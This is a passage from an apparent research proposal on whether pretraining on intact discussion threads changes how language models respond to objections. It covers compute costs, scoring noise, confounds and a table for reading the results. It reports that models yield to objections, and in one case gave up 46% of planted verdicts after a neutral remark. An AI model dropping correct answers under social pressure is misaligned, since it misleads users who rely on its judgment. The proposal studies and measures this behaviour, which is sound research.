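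Tice and colleagues report that each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. Five versions with three runs each would take 300,000 hours. Training one model without replies for 90% of the way and then branching into 15 short runs would take roughly 48,000. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect by changing only the last 10% of training. However, this plan tests whether threads help late in training, and the shared start hides some of the variation between runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes repeating the last 10% of a run three times. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, although scores on one test differed by 1.7.

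Better scoring can reduce noise with little extra work. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Signal and Noise* (2025) that a model's score on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints, and that averaging scores over several checkpoints made comparisons more reliable. Madaan and colleagues found that scoring the probability of an answer, instead of marking it right or wrong, raised the signal-to-noise ratio on the same test from 46 to 382. A developer could likewise measure both whether an objection changes the model's answer and how far it shifts the model's probabilities.

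### How the result could mislead

Small models may be unable to follow the test's format. After 210 billion tokens, Madaan and colleagues' models scored 25.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when they had to choose a letter, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The same models scored 37.5% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers. A model of about a billion parameters, the size Soldaini and colleagues used for Dolma's data ablations, would probably be guessing too, and if its guess changed after an objection, the change would look like yielding.

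Yao and colleagues had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter after the objection. Huang and Cai screen every checkpoint with questions whose answers are known and also send a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned 46% of its planted verdicts after that remark alone. Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining to teach their base models the format.

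Automated judges may respond to style, so if a model trained on threads writes more bluntly, a judge could mistake its bluntness for disagreement. For multiple-choice questions, measuring the probability the model assigns to each answer avoids this. Yao and colleagues found that the most probable letter matched the one the model wrote at least 98.5% of the time in nearly every setting. For longer replies, people should check a sample from each model without knowing which model wrote it. Every model also needs the same opportunity to reason before answering, since *Room to Reconsider* reports that this can change the result.

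A lower regressive rate may only mean that the model was more confident to begin with. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made a model's typical lead for its preferred answer two to twenty times larger, without a matching gain in accuracy. They therefore compare models on answers held with equal confidence, and a comparison of corpora should do the same.

Some effects may also appear by chance. Five pairs of versions, four behaviours and two training stages make 40 comparisons, and about two would reach the 5% significance level even if threads had no effect. The developer should choose one main comparison before training starts. A good choice is intact threads against wrong parents in the tuned model, scored by the progressive rate minus the regressive rate.

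### What each pattern of results would mean

In the table, a version does better if its model has a higher progressive rate minus regressive rate.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Intact threads do better than wrong parents | Models learn from seeing objections with their real answers, so the links to parent messages are worth keeping |
| Orphaned replies do as well as intact threads, and both do better than no replies | The words and facts in the replies help, and separate messages are enough |
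| Wrong parents do as well as intact threads, and both do better than orphaned replies | Conversational layout helps, so synthetic dialogue might work too |
| Removing concessions lowers both rates equally | Concessions make a model readier to yield but no better at judging objections |
| Removing concessions lowers mainly the progressive rate | Concessions teach a model to accept good corrections |
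| Base models differ, but tuned models do not | This tuning recipe hides or erases the effect |
| Tuned models differ, but base models do not | Threads change how a model responds to later training, or the base models could not follow the test |

The developer could test whether tuning hid the effect or erased it by training each tuned model on the same small set of balanced preference pairs. If the model trained on intact threads learns faster from these pairs, some of the effect survived tuning. Tsui's "Wait" prompt could test the same thing for self-correction.

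If the comparison finds no difference between versions, the conclusion depends on the margin of error. A range of −1 to +1 points for the total effect would suggest that threads hardly matter at this scale, and a developer could decide whether to keep them based on other considerations, such as privacy. A range of −6 to +6 would leave the question open.

A model trained on intact threads could also do worse than one trained without replies. If the main change is a lower progressive rate, the model has probably learned to defend itself by imitating the many people in threads who never back down. Extra concessions might then help, which the sixth version would test. If the regressive rate rises instead, the threads may contain too many people who gave in to bad arguments, and more concessions of the same kind would make the problem worse.
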